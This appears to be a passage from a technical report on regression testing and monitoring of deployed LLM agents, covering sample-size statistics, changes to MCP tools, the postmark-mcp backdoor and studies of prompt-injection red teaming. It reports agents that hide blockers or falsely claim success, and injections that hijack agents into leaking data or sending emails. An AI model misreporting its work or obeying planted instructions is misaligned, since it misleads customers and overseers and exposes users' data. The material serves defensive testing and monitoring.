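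OpenAI reported a similar pattern in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. But in two of them, it more often failed to mention what had blocked its work, such as a missing file. A refund agent with this problem could tell a customer that the money is on its way after the payment service has returned an error. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A shop with its own harness would have to notice the problem and write such instructions itself.

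A team can count changed decisions without first working out which ones are correct. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a disagreement statistic for this purpose:

D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ]

x is a request drawn from the agent's normal traffic, and g is the type of outcome a version chooses, such as answering, declining, passing the case to a person or authorizing an action. The team estimates D on its regression suite. If the old and new versions choose different outcomes on 14 of 200 requests, D is 7%, and someone should review those 14.

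D counts a corrected mistake the same as a new one. It also misses changes within an outcome type. If the old version refunds $40 and the new one refunds $400, both outcomes are "refund", so D stays at zero. Abbas and colleagues point out this second limitation and recommend using D alongside tests of correctness.

Random variation can also change test results when the model has not changed. If an agent approves a borderline request 90% of the time and passes it to staff the other 10%, two runs of the same version will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A team should therefore measure how often two runs of the old version disagree, then check whether the old and new versions disagree more often than that.

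### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the old version handles return periods correctly in 95% of runs, and the team wants to notice if the new version manages only 90%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the drop. The standard formula for the number of runs per version, a variant of which Bhardwaj also uses, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

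The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.90, n is about 432, or 435 with a slightly more careful version of the formula. If the team tests only for a drop, as Bhardwaj does, about 340 runs per version are enough. The size of the drop affects n much more than these refinements do, since detecting a fall to 85% would take only about 140 runs per version.

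Most teams would probably consider 435 runs for one risk group too many. But by the same formula, a gate that uses 50 runs per version and blocks only statistically significant drops will miss a fall from 95% to 90% about 85% of the time, and the team may believe it has tested those updates.

The 435 runs also have to be independent. Running 87 tasks five times each gives 435 runs, but an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. The effective number of runs is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. If ρ is 0.5, the divisor for five runs per task is 3, and the 435 runs are equivalent to only 145 independent ones. Adding tasks would be better than adding repeats, but writing new tasks takes work.

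Testing risk groups separately raises the number of false alarms, just as repeating the checks every week does. If the suite tests 20 groups at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of causing at least one false alarm and setting off an investigation. The simplest correction is to test each group at 0.25%, which is 5% divided by 20. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but catching the same drop then takes about 830 runs per group and version. Bhardwaj's software uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict. It applies the 0.25% level only to the group with the strongest evidence of a change and relaxes the level step by step for the others.

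To estimate the cost, assume one run of the refund agent takes a minute and costs $0.10, including the LLM judge, and the shop can do 50 runs at once.

| Test plan for a drop from 95% to 90% | Runs per group and version | Total new runs | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One risk group | 435 | 870 | $87 | 0.3 |
| 20 groups, no correction | 435 | 17,400 | $1,740 | 5.8 |
| 20 groups, corrected | 830 | 33,200 | $3,320 | 11.1 |
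| 20 groups, corrected and paired | 415 | 16,600 | $1,660 | 5.5 |
| The same, with stored results for the old version | 415 | 8,300 | $830 | 2.8 |

The corrected test would fit into one night and cost about as much as a few days of an engineer's time. The same test could be unaffordable for an agent that does longer tasks. At $3.98 per task, the undiscounted cost of running Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis' index, the 33,200 runs would cost about $132,000. Staff time can also cost more than computing. If the new version fails 5% of its 16,600 runs and a reviewer needs three minutes to read each failure, the review takes about 42 hours.

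### Testing both versions on the same tasks

The fourth row of the table relies on a paired test. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the team counts only those where one succeeds and the other fails, because the rest don't show which version is better. If the versions are equally good, negative flips should be about as common as fixes. McNemar's test is the usual way to check this.

If the new version breaks 6% of the tasks and fixes 1%, a paired test needs about 218 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the net drop of five percentage points, while an unpaired test needs 435. In a typical result, the new version breaks 13 of the 218 tasks and fixes 2. If breaking and fixing were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. With the correction for 20 groups, the paired test needs 415 tasks per group and the unpaired test needs 830.

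How much pairing saves depends on how much the two versions' failures overlap. If their failures were unrelated, they would disagree on 14% of tasks and pairing would save nothing. Two models in the same harness probably fail on many of the same hard tasks, so pairing is likely to save something, but a team would have to measure how much. Pairing also gives reviewers less to read, because they can start with the tasks where the versions disagree, which include every negative flip.

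Pairing requires results from the old version on the same tasks. If the shop has kept them from the last release, only the new version needs fresh runs, which halves the bill again, as Bhardwaj points out. The comparison is fair only if the tools, policy pages and scoring have not changed since then. Teams also have good reason to save a model's full results while they can still run it, since the provider may later withdraw it.

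### Rerunning the suite every day

A team can also rerun its suite on a schedule, without waiting for an announced update or an alarm from an endpoint test. In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) describe a system that does this for customer-service agents at their company, Yellow.ai. A language model reads an agent's written requirements and drafts the tests, which staff then edit. Each test contains a script of customer messages, fixed replies from the agent's tools and a list of pass criteria, such as the agent checking a customer's account before asking why they want to cancel.

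Every day the system plays each script against the deployed prompt, and an LLM judge marks each criterion as passed or failed. If a test that used to pass now fails, a model looks for the part of the prompt responsible and rewrites it. The system then reruns the tests and repeats the cycle until they all pass, normally up to ten times. A person reviews the new prompt before it goes live. Early versions rewrote the whole prompt after a failure, but this often broke tests that had been passing, so the system now changes only the sections identified as the cause.

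Chaitanya and Gundakaram ran the system on 35 agents for 21 days, with an average of 52 tests per agent. Of the 735 daily runs, 728 found no failures. The other seven found regressions in four agents, and the system repaired all of them within 24 hours. At a hypothetical $0.10 per test, a daily run for an average agent would cost about $1,900 a year.

The seven regressions may not all have been real. The study included about 38,000 individual tests, so a random failure rate of roughly one in 5,500 would be enough to produce seven failed days without any change in the model. Teams could guard against this by rerunning a failed test several times before rewriting the prompt.

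The 728 clean runs are also limited evidence that the agent works reliably for customers. For 52 tests to pass together on 99% of days, each must pass about 99.98% of the time. The setup partly explains this consistency, because the system had already rewritten the prompts until they passed these same tests, used temperature 0 and gave the same tool replies every day. In live use, customers phrase things differently and tools return errors. GPT-4.1 served as both agent and judge, so it could have overlooked its own mistakes. The paper doesn't compare the daily results with complaints or with human reviews of live conversations. Its 99% "production reliability" is the share of test runs that were clean, and the share of customers who got correct service could be quite different.

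When a good version passes a test almost every time, a single failure is strong evidence of a regression. The team therefore needs far fewer runs than it would for a task with a 95% success rate. If an update lowered the success rate on all 52 tests to 95%, there would be a 93% chance of at least one failure on the first day. If it lowered the rate on only one test to 90%, that test would take ten days on average to fail.

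### Cheaper tests and what they miss

Running only part of the suite saves money, but the best part to run depends on the purpose. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of choosing tasks, using published results for agents on ten benchmarks. One method sorted tasks by features such as type, topic and length, then took one from each category in turn. For an agent running GPT-5.2 Codex on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, running the 100 tasks this method chose cost $47, compared with $225 for all 500. The success rate on those 100 was within 0.8 percentage points of the rate on the full benchmark. The median error for the 13 agents tested on that benchmark was 1.8 points, compared with 3.3 for tasks chosen at random. On a competitive programming benchmark, though, the same method was off by 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice.

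Having a language model rate each task's difficulty in advance, then running the hardest tasks, was a better way to find failures. With GPT-5.2 Codex, 100 tasks chosen this way revealed 53 failures, about twice as many as a random 100. But the agent failed 136 of the 500 tasks, so this subset still missed 61% of the failures. Because the subset consisted of hard tasks, it was also a poor guide to overall performance, with a median error of 25.8 points. Hard tasks also tend to take longer, so the median cost was $80.

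*Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose tasks using records of the agent's earlier runs. The method groups tasks by how often the agent solved them, then picks from each group the tasks on which it behaved most typically. A subset of 10% used about 90% fewer tokens than the full suite. When the model or its settings changed, the estimated success rate was typically off by about four percentage points, and by 8.6 in the worst case. A typical random subset of the same size was off by nearly 14 points in its worst case, and the worst such subset was off by 32.

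An error of four points would still make it hard to see a drop from 95% to 90%. Ayyad and colleagues warn that one wrong estimate can hide a real drop or cause a team to reject a good update. A subset of typical tasks may also miss rare dangers, such as a forged approval in a delivery note. A shop could use a subset for ordinary refunds and still run every test in its security groups.

A team can also save runs by stopping once the result is clear. Bhardwaj uses the sequential probability ratio test, which keeps a running score. Suppose a success rate of 90% is acceptable and 80% is not, with a 5% chance of failing a good version and a 10% chance of passing a bad one. Each success then subtracts 0.118 from the score and each failure adds 0.693. Testing ends with a pass at −2.25 or a fail at +2.89, so a version can pass after 20 straight successes or fail after five straight failures. On average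 the test takes a little over 50 runs, about half as many as a fixed-length test would need against the same pass mark.

In Bhardwaj's experiment, this method cut the number of runs by 78%, from 100 to 22. However, the agents passed every run, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. The experiment therefore measured how quickly the test approves a working agent, not how many faults it misses. Bhardwaj also reports savings of 100% from analysing stored runs, but this can't fully test a replacement model, which has no stored runs yet. He acknowledges that a new version always needs some new runs.

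*EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent's run partway through a single task and predicts the result from the steps so far. This suits long programming tasks, where an agent may go wrong early and never recover. It seems riskier for refunds, because the agent sends the payment request near the end, and a run that looked fine until then could still pay out the wrong amount.

Asgari et al. and Ayyad et al. measured how well a subset of tasks reflects one version's success rate or failures. Neither study counted how many negative flips a smaller suite would miss, which is what a team replacing a model most needs to know. A team with full results for two past versions can find this number without running more tests, by listing the tasks that flipped and counting how many the smaller suite would have included.

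## Changing tools and data, and attackers who adapt

Regression suites usually keep an agent's surroundings fixed. Each run uses the same made-up order record and tool replies, so that a change in the results points to the model or the harness. The suite therefore can't show what happens when the real payment service changes or somebody edits the returns page. It also contains only attacks the team already knows about.

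### How an agent learns what a tool does

An agent that uses a payment service reads the service's documentation each time it works, whereas a conventional program calls the service through code that a programmer wrote after reading the documentation. Many agents get the documentation through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. The service's owner runs an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software requests a list of these tools from the server and gives it to the model. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that defines the inputs. The model chooses a tool and writes the inputs, and the software sends the call to the server.

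The description is in effect part of the agent's prompt, even though another company writes it. Suppose the payment service adds a sentence to its refund tool's description: "Leave the amount blank to refund the whole order." A customer who bought a $40 kettle and a $160 coffee machine in one order complains about the kettle. The agent might leave the amount blank and refund the full $200. If the shop enforces its $100 limit by checking the amount field, the refund could also get past the limit.

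A tool's results can also change. If the order system starts writing the month first, a delivery on 3 April appears as 04/03. An agent that reads this as 4 March will refuse refunds that are due. A server can declare a schema for its results, and the agent's software can reject results that don't fit it. But this check can miss a reordered date or a switch from dollars to cents, because the new values can still fit the schema.

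The specification allows the tool list to change over time. It recommends, but doesn't require, that servers notify clients of changes, and only subscribed clients get the notices. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post of 28 July promises at least twelve months' warning before a feature is removed from the protocol. That promise doesn't cover individual servers, whose owners can rewrite a tool's description at any time.

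These changes matter more as agents modify outside systems more often. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 public tools, in which tools that directly modify outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

### How often tools change

Developers can list their servers in an official public registry. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions. For 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning the description or destination changed but the identifiers did not. 370 servers (4.2%) kept the same registry name while their network address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most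 of these moves were routine migrations, but points out that neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed 19,099 servers over 89 days and found less change than Kraishan did. Within 30 days, 11.9% of servers changed anything in their registry record and 3.3% changed their description. About three-quarters never changed, while the most active 5% made 61% of all changes. Much of the gap between the studies arises because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with only one version. Including them lowers the figure to 21%, close to the 19% that Bharti measured over 89 days, although Kraishan's data go back eleven months.

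Neither study measured how the text that agents read changes over time. The registry description is limited to 100 characters, and the registry doesn't record descriptions of individual tools. Kraishan recovered 69,027 tool definitions from the servers' source code, but only from one snapshot. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) came closer by comparing 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The researchers also tested remotely hosted servers every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

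Many of these projects are obscure. The median server in Kraishan's census had one star on GitHub, the code-sharing site. A payment company with paying customers probably changes its tools more carefully, so a shop shouldn't assume that half its integrations will break within a few months.

### What altered tools do to agents

To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues took 123 working servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model edit them over five rounds. The model could add, merge or remove tools, change their parameters and rewrite descriptions, but it had to preserve what the tools already did. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and the edited tools, and an LLM judge scored how well they completed each task from 1 to 10.

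| Model | Original tools | After five rounds of edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |

In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the ticket tool's original description, it entered the city names and got every train. The edited description mentioned that the agent could look up station codes with another tool. The agent looked them up, searched between just two stations and missed the other trains. Its score fell from a perfect 10 to 5, even though the ticket tool still worked and nobody had changed the agent.

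Adding tools and rewriting their descriptions did the most damage on average, while removing tools had little effect. In the three models above, planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%. Malformed calls and wrong tool choices did not increase significantly, so an alarm that counts failed calls would probably miss much of the damage.

The experiment may exaggerate the harm. Liu and colleagues generated the tasks from the original tools and discarded those that didn't seem solvable with them, which favors the original tools. A second test, with 50 real older versions of servers and 86 tasks, has a similar problem. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones. The researchers take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same trouble, but this time the agent did worse with the older tools. Together, the results suggest that agents do worse when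 the tools differ from those the tasks were written for, but they don't show that updates generally make tools harder to use. A shop may still have this problem, since it wrote its prompt and tests for the tools it had at the time.

### The postmark-mcp package

Some updates are malicious. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public store of JavaScript packages. It let agents send email through Postmark, a delivery service that had no involvement in the package. According to Postmark's *Security Alert*, the publisher built trust over 15 versions and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16 that secretly copied emails to an outside server. A public malware record, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. Koi, the security firm that discovered the backdoor, found that it was a single added line.

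The agent would have had no sign of this, because it called the same tool, the email went out and the tool reported success. A regression suite that checked whether customers received the right message would have passed. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but copies already installed kept working and forwarding mail.

It is unclear how many organizations the backdoor affected. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, guessed about 300, assuming that the package had 1,500 downloads a week and that a fifth of the copies were in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total, and a download doesn't prove that anyone used the package.

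It is also unclear how long the publisher took to build trust. Koi describes a tool that had become part of developers' daily work, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, the publisher released all the harmless versions within about two days, and a team that took 15 releases to mean a long record would have been wrong.

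### Stale documents and accumulated memory

An agent typically finds a policy by searching the shop's pages for text that resembles the customer's question. The old and new returns pages use nearly the same words, so this search is an unreliable way to find the current one. Suppose that, after the extension to 60 days described earlier, the agent fetches the old page 30% of the time, and 10% of requests arrive between day 31 and day 60. About 3% of all requests would then be wrongly refused. A regression suite that uses a stored copy of the new page will pass every time, and the drop in refunds could easily go unnoticed in the weekly total.

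A simple check is to ask the agent questions with known answers every day, wording them in several ways and using the live pages. Whoever changes the policy also has to update the expected answer, and the check covers only the pages somebody thought to ask about. The shop should also record which passages the agent retrieved for each customer. Otherwise, the shop will find it much harder to tell later whether bad data or the model caused an error.

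An agent's stored memory can change its decisions even when every document is correct, as it did in Shao and colleagues' experiments. To check for this, a team can run its test suite twice, once with the agent's current memory and once with an empty one, and read the cases where the decisions differ. This doubles the computing bill. If the memory is the cause, the team can restore an earlier copy if it kept one, but the agent then also loses any useful notes it has made since.

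*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a paper on systems in which several agents work together, reports much larger effects. Task success falls from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifted ones, and human interventions rise from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. These figures come entirely from 847 simulated workflows, and Rath also generated the labels for correct and incorrect results. Some passages read as though the data came from real financial firms, but the methods section describes only simulated ones.

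The comparison is also partly circular. Rath scores each system with an index:

ASI = 0.30 × C + 0.25 × T + 0.25 × I + 0.20 × B

C stands for the consistency of responses, T for patterns of tool use, I for coordination between agents and B for staying within expected behaviour. Each is an average of three measures scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. Systems below 0.70 count as drifted and those above 0.85 as stable. One of the measures in B is how often people have to intervene, so drifted systems will tend to need more intervention by definition. The paper therefore provides no evidence of how quickly real agents get worse. Its measures of tool use could still help a team decide what to log.

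### Why a fixed set of attacks loses value

Attackers, unlike ordinary customers, choose their words based on how the agent has failed before. If a defence stops 99% of planted instructions, an attacker who tries 300 independent variations has a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99^300). An attacker who learns from each failed attempt should need fewer. A fixed test set measures how well the defence handles old attempts, which attackers have good reason to abandon.

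*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a test in which a model with access to tools retrieves content containing planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the model uses an email or calendar function to send private information, such as a passport number, to the attacker. The researchers used three automated methods to search for text that worked across many conversations, then measured its success rate on 500 new examples. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one method succeeded more than 70% of the time in every setting.

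The researchers next added eight defences, one at a time. They tested each one with attack text developed against the undefended model, then ran the attack methods again with the defence in place. The second, adaptive attack did at least as well as the first in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and method, but worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defences interfere with the search for attacks without making the model safe, so a team should test with both old and new attacks.

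Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with correct responses. The table shows how much the apparent benefit of this training depended on the test. For the new attacks, it gives the result for the most successful of the three methods.

| Test | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of 1,799 prompts with old attacks | 92% | 18% |
| New attacks that send the data out by email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
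| New attacks that send the data out through a calendar event | 100% | 94.6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the first is an average over many attacks and five tools, while the others are results for the best attack text found in one scenario. Still, a team that ran only the fixed set would have concluded that it had solved most of the problem. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the new attacks. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool or the five in the fixed set, so unfamiliar tools alone don't explain the difference.

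Adding a warning to the prompt, after the retrieved text, helped much more in the calendar scenario. It reduced the strongest method's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. Even at 6.2%, an attacker who reached 1,000 similar users would succeed with about 62. Because the warning was an instruction not to reveal private information, it could also block sharing that the user wants. All of these tests targeted 2025 models directly, without the extra safeguards in Google's products, so a team can't use the rates to judge how vulnerable its current agent is.

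Changing the model or adding a tool can make an agent easier to attack. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to hijack, because they also follow the attacker's instructions better. The risk also depends on which tools an agent has together, according to a March blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026). The refund agent reads private order data and delivery notes that strangers can write. If the shop adds a tool for sending email, an instruction planted in a note could make the agent email customers' addresses to an attacker, even if each tool is safe alone.

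### OpenAI's continuous search for attacks

If attackers keep searching for weaknesses, defenders can search for them too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for Atlas, a browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to train a language model to attack the agent, and it runs this process in a loop.

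1. The attacking model proposes an injection.
2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent on the attacks that worked and uses them to improve its other safeguards.
5. The search starts again against the updated agent.

The search found attacks that got the agent to carry out harmful tasks taking tens or hundreds of steps. Some used strategies that human red teamers had not found. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation instead. OpenAI then released a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users.

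The post shows that the search finds real weaknesses, but it gives no success rates before or after the update, so it doesn't show how much the fixes helped. OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

A team that uses another company's model can't fully copy OpenAI's process for attacking and improving its own agent. OpenAI's attacking model has access to reasoning that the company hides from outsiders. When an attack succeeds, OpenAI can retrain the agent, while the team can only change the agent's prompt, tools, permissions or model provider.

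### Checks and what they miss

No single check covers all of these changes. The table applies four common ones to the refund agent.

| Check | Installed tool turns malicious | Remote tool's description changes | Remote tool's results change | Customer plants instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinning versions | Keeps the old version in use | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Renewed approval of descriptions | Misses it if the description stays the same | Stops it until someone approves | Misses it | Misses it |
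| Alerts on unusual tool calls | Misses harm inside the tool | May notice the effects | May notice the effects | May notice the resulting action |
| Recurring red teaming | Usually misses it | Only if run again afterwards | Usually misses it | Can find the weakness in advance |

A team can pin an installed tool as it would a software library, and store a hash, a short code computed from the tool's files that changes if the files do. Teams that had pinned postmark-mcp at 1.0.15 would not have received the backdoor automatically. Pinning doesn't help if the first version a team installs is already malicious. A remote server's code runs on someone else's machine, so the team can pin little more than the address. Kraishan recommends pinning at least the address and alerting the user if the host changes.

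Pinned tools also miss security fixes, so someone has to review and install updates. Comparing the last two versions of postmark-mcp would have shown one suspicious line, but most updates are much longer. A team could instead wait two weeks before installing any update. That would have been long enough for postmark-mcp, because OSV published its record nine days after the malicious release, going by ThaiCERT's date. But the delay would also leave known security holes open for two weeks.

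Under renewed approval, the software stores a hash of every tool's name, description and schemas, and checks it each time the agent connects. If the hash has changed, the software disables the tool until a person has compared the old and new text. This can catch the new sentence about leaving the amount blank, but not a change in the tool's behaviour that leaves its description the same. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) reports that mismatches between what users or agents expect and what a server supports are common anyway.

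The amount of reading depends on how often descriptions change. Bharti counted about two description changes a day per 1,000 servers in the registry. At that rate, a shop with ten servers would see about seven a year. But the servers in Liu and colleagues' study had published an average of 18 versions each, roughly one a month since MCP appeared, and a single version can change many tools. Each alarm also stops work until somebody responds. To limit the disruption, the shop could block only the tools that move money and let the agent keep using those that only read data.

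Some alarms will be trivial. Bharti once compared hashes without first removing stray spaces, a step the original software had included, and wrongly marked 34 of 781 records as out of date. Comparing hashes takes so little computing that teams can check every server. Checking only the servers that change most often would save little and miss many changes. In Bharti's data, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next.

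Alerts on unusual tool calls flag actions that don't fit the agent's normal pattern. One method, suggested by Rath's index, is to compare how often the agent uses each tool from one period to the next. If the refund agent paid out in 400 of 1,000 conversations last week and 460 of 1,000 this week, a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.007. The cause could be an attack, a changed tool or a faulty batch of kettles, and someone has to find out which. An attacker who obtains ten refunds of $90 would raise the count only from 400 to 410, well within ordinary variation.

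Fixed rules can catch smaller thefts, such as a second refund for the same order, but they don't help if the harm happens inside the tool. The log of the agent's calls to postmark-mcp would have looked normal, because the package added the extra recipient after receiving the call. Koi advised users to search their email logs instead, which requires a record that the tool doesn't control.

Filters on incoming text can raise many false alarms. Shi and colleagues tested one that flags statistically unusual text, set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless documents. At that rate, if the refund agent reads 5,000 delivery notes a day, the filter would raise about 50 false alarms daily. In the tests, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because attack text written in ordinary language doesn't look unusual.

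In recurring red teaming, the team searches for successful attacks on a schedule and whenever the model, the prompt or the set of tools changes. It adds each successful attack to its regression suite to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. If a search finds nothing, a different method or a larger budget might still succeed. In Google's calendar scenario, one method never succeeded against Gemini 2.5, while another reached a 94.6% success rate.

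The successful method needed 2,160 queries. At the $0.10 per run assumed earlier for the refund agent, a similar search would cost $216 for one scenario. The least efficient search in the same study took about 125,000 queries, which would cost about $12,500. The shop also needs someone who can fix the weaknesses found, and a separate copy of the agent with a fake payment service so that successful attacks don't send real money. After each fix, the team has to rerun its ordinary tests, because a fix that blocks attacks in delivery notes may also make the agent ignore a genuine request to leave the parcel with a neighbour.

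## Scoring live traffic: studies of automated judges and human auditors

Live behaviour is worth checking because test suites and red teaming cover only the requests and attacks that a team, or its software, came up with in advance, and because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. Few teams can read every real conversation, so many use an LLM judge to score them. The scores are useful only if the team knows how often the judge is wrong. Meta's judges had been in production for over a year when an audit showed that they detected one important kind of fault no better than chance, as Luo and Gao (2026) report in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*.

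### From a conversation to an alert

Live monitoring starts with a trace, a record of every step the agent took on one task. For a refund, the trace contains the customer's messages, the order record and policy passages the agent retrieved, the payment request, the payment service's response and the final reply. OpenTelemetry, a standard for such records, has common conventions for agents, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). As with test runs, a team should also store the versions of the model, prompt and tools.

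Traces let a team score each step separately, which helps it find the causes of problems. In a pilot of *AgentEval* (2026), a tool that scores steps this way, an agent got worse at writing database queries after a provider updated its model. The step scores showed that the problem was in code generation, so the team could make a targeted fix. Before the pilot, 12 engineers estimated that diagnosing an incident took a median of 4.2 hours.

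*Eval-driven development*, a guide from Airbnb by Girme, Miller and colleagues, gives a simplified example in which a team samples 5% of live traffic each day. Code catches obvious faults such as broken formatting, LLM judges score qualities that need interpretation, and people review the conversations that either flags. Airbnb removes identifying details before anyone reads a conversation. Privacy rules can also restrict what staff may read, as they did when Anthropic investigated its 2025 serving faults.

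If the shop handles 2,000 refund conversations a day, a 5% sample contains 100. Reading them at three minutes each would take five hours, so a judge saves a lot of labour. But a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000 would turn up in the sample only once every ten days on average. The alternative is to score everything with a cheaper judge. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a team doing this for an agent that diagnoses cloud outages. The company uses small, self-hosted models to score hundreds of traces a day, each with several dozen steps.

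People also need to read some conversations that the judge did not flag. If they read only flagged ones, they can count the judge's false alarms but not the faults it missed.

Finally, the team sets a rule for raising an alert, for example when the share of flagged conversations is well above its usual level. That share can also rise because customers are asking harder questions. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent in production, therefore separates round-the-clock inspection of live traffic from the frozen tests that compare a new version with the old one.

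### Why the true outcome is often missing

Ideally, the shop would compare each decision with what later proved correct. But a customer the agent wrongly refused may complain two weeks later, dispute the charge with a bank after a month, or just stop shopping there. A customer who received $400 instead of $40 has little reason to report the mistake. By the time a pattern appears in the complaints, the agent may be running on a different model.

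Ratings arrive sooner, but few people give them. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant for NVIDIA's employees that answered about 2,000 queries a week. It received 495 thumbs-down in three months, roughly 2% of queries. Unhappy users were more likely to respond, and many gave no reason. DoorDash relied mostly on employee feedback and manual testing while developing its ordering agent. In *Building Ask DoorDash (Part 3)*, Xu, Flores and Jain (2026) describe those signals as sparse and skewed toward scenarios the team already knew about.

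The agent's own account isn't a reliable substitute. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. Agents that explicitly reported whether they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. LLM judges that read the traces had trouble detecting these false reports. On a second benchmark, no combination of judge model and prompt scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

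When another system records the true outcome, a short program can check the agent's reply against it. Comparing the refund amount in the reply with the payment service's log would catch a $40 refund that went out as 40 cents. But no log shows whether the kettle arrived broken, or whether the agent was right to make an exception to the policy. For those questions, the shop has to use an automated judge, a human auditor or both.

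### Net detection rate

Suppose a judge flags 70% of the conversations in which the agent failed and wrongly flags 15% of the good ones. These are its true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). If p is the true failure rate, the share of conversations the judge should flag on average is

expected measured rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

The difference TPR − FPR is the net detection rate (NDR), which medical statisticians know as Youden's J. The formula then becomes

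expected measured rate = FPR + NDR × p

Here the NDR is 0.55. The table shows what happens if an update raises the true failure rate from 10% to 14%.

| Share of all conversations | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Failures the judge flags | 7.0% | 9.8% |
| Good conversations the judge flags | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| Measured failure rate | 20.5% | 22.7% |

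The true rate rises by four percentage points, but the measured rate rises by only 2.2, or 55% as much. Before the update, about two-thirds of the flagged conversations are false alarms, and someone may have to read them.

A team that knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the measured rate and dividing by the NDR: (22.7% − 15%) / 0.55 = 14%. However, dividing by the NDR magnifies random variation. With a perfect judge, the formula for comparing two versions on a test suite gives a sample of about 1,030 conversations from before the update and 1,030 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting this rise. With this judge, the shop needs about 5,480 of each. At 100 sampled conversations a day, collecting the post-update sample would take 55 days instead of 10. It would take three days if the judge scored all 2,000 daily conversations.

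### Meta's audits

Luo and Gao studied agents that answer customers on behalf of other businesses, using each business's catalogue, price list and written procedures. When such an agent gives a poor answer, somebody has to decide who should fix it. If the business's return policy was available and the agent misread it, the fault lies with the model. If the business never supplied a policy, Meta can only ask for one. The system therefore assigns each conversation to one of seven outcomes:

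- full resolution
- partial resolution
- an invalid conversation, such as spam, that the agent handled well
- an unfinished conversation that the agent handled well
- a model fault only
- missing business data only
- both a model fault and missing business data

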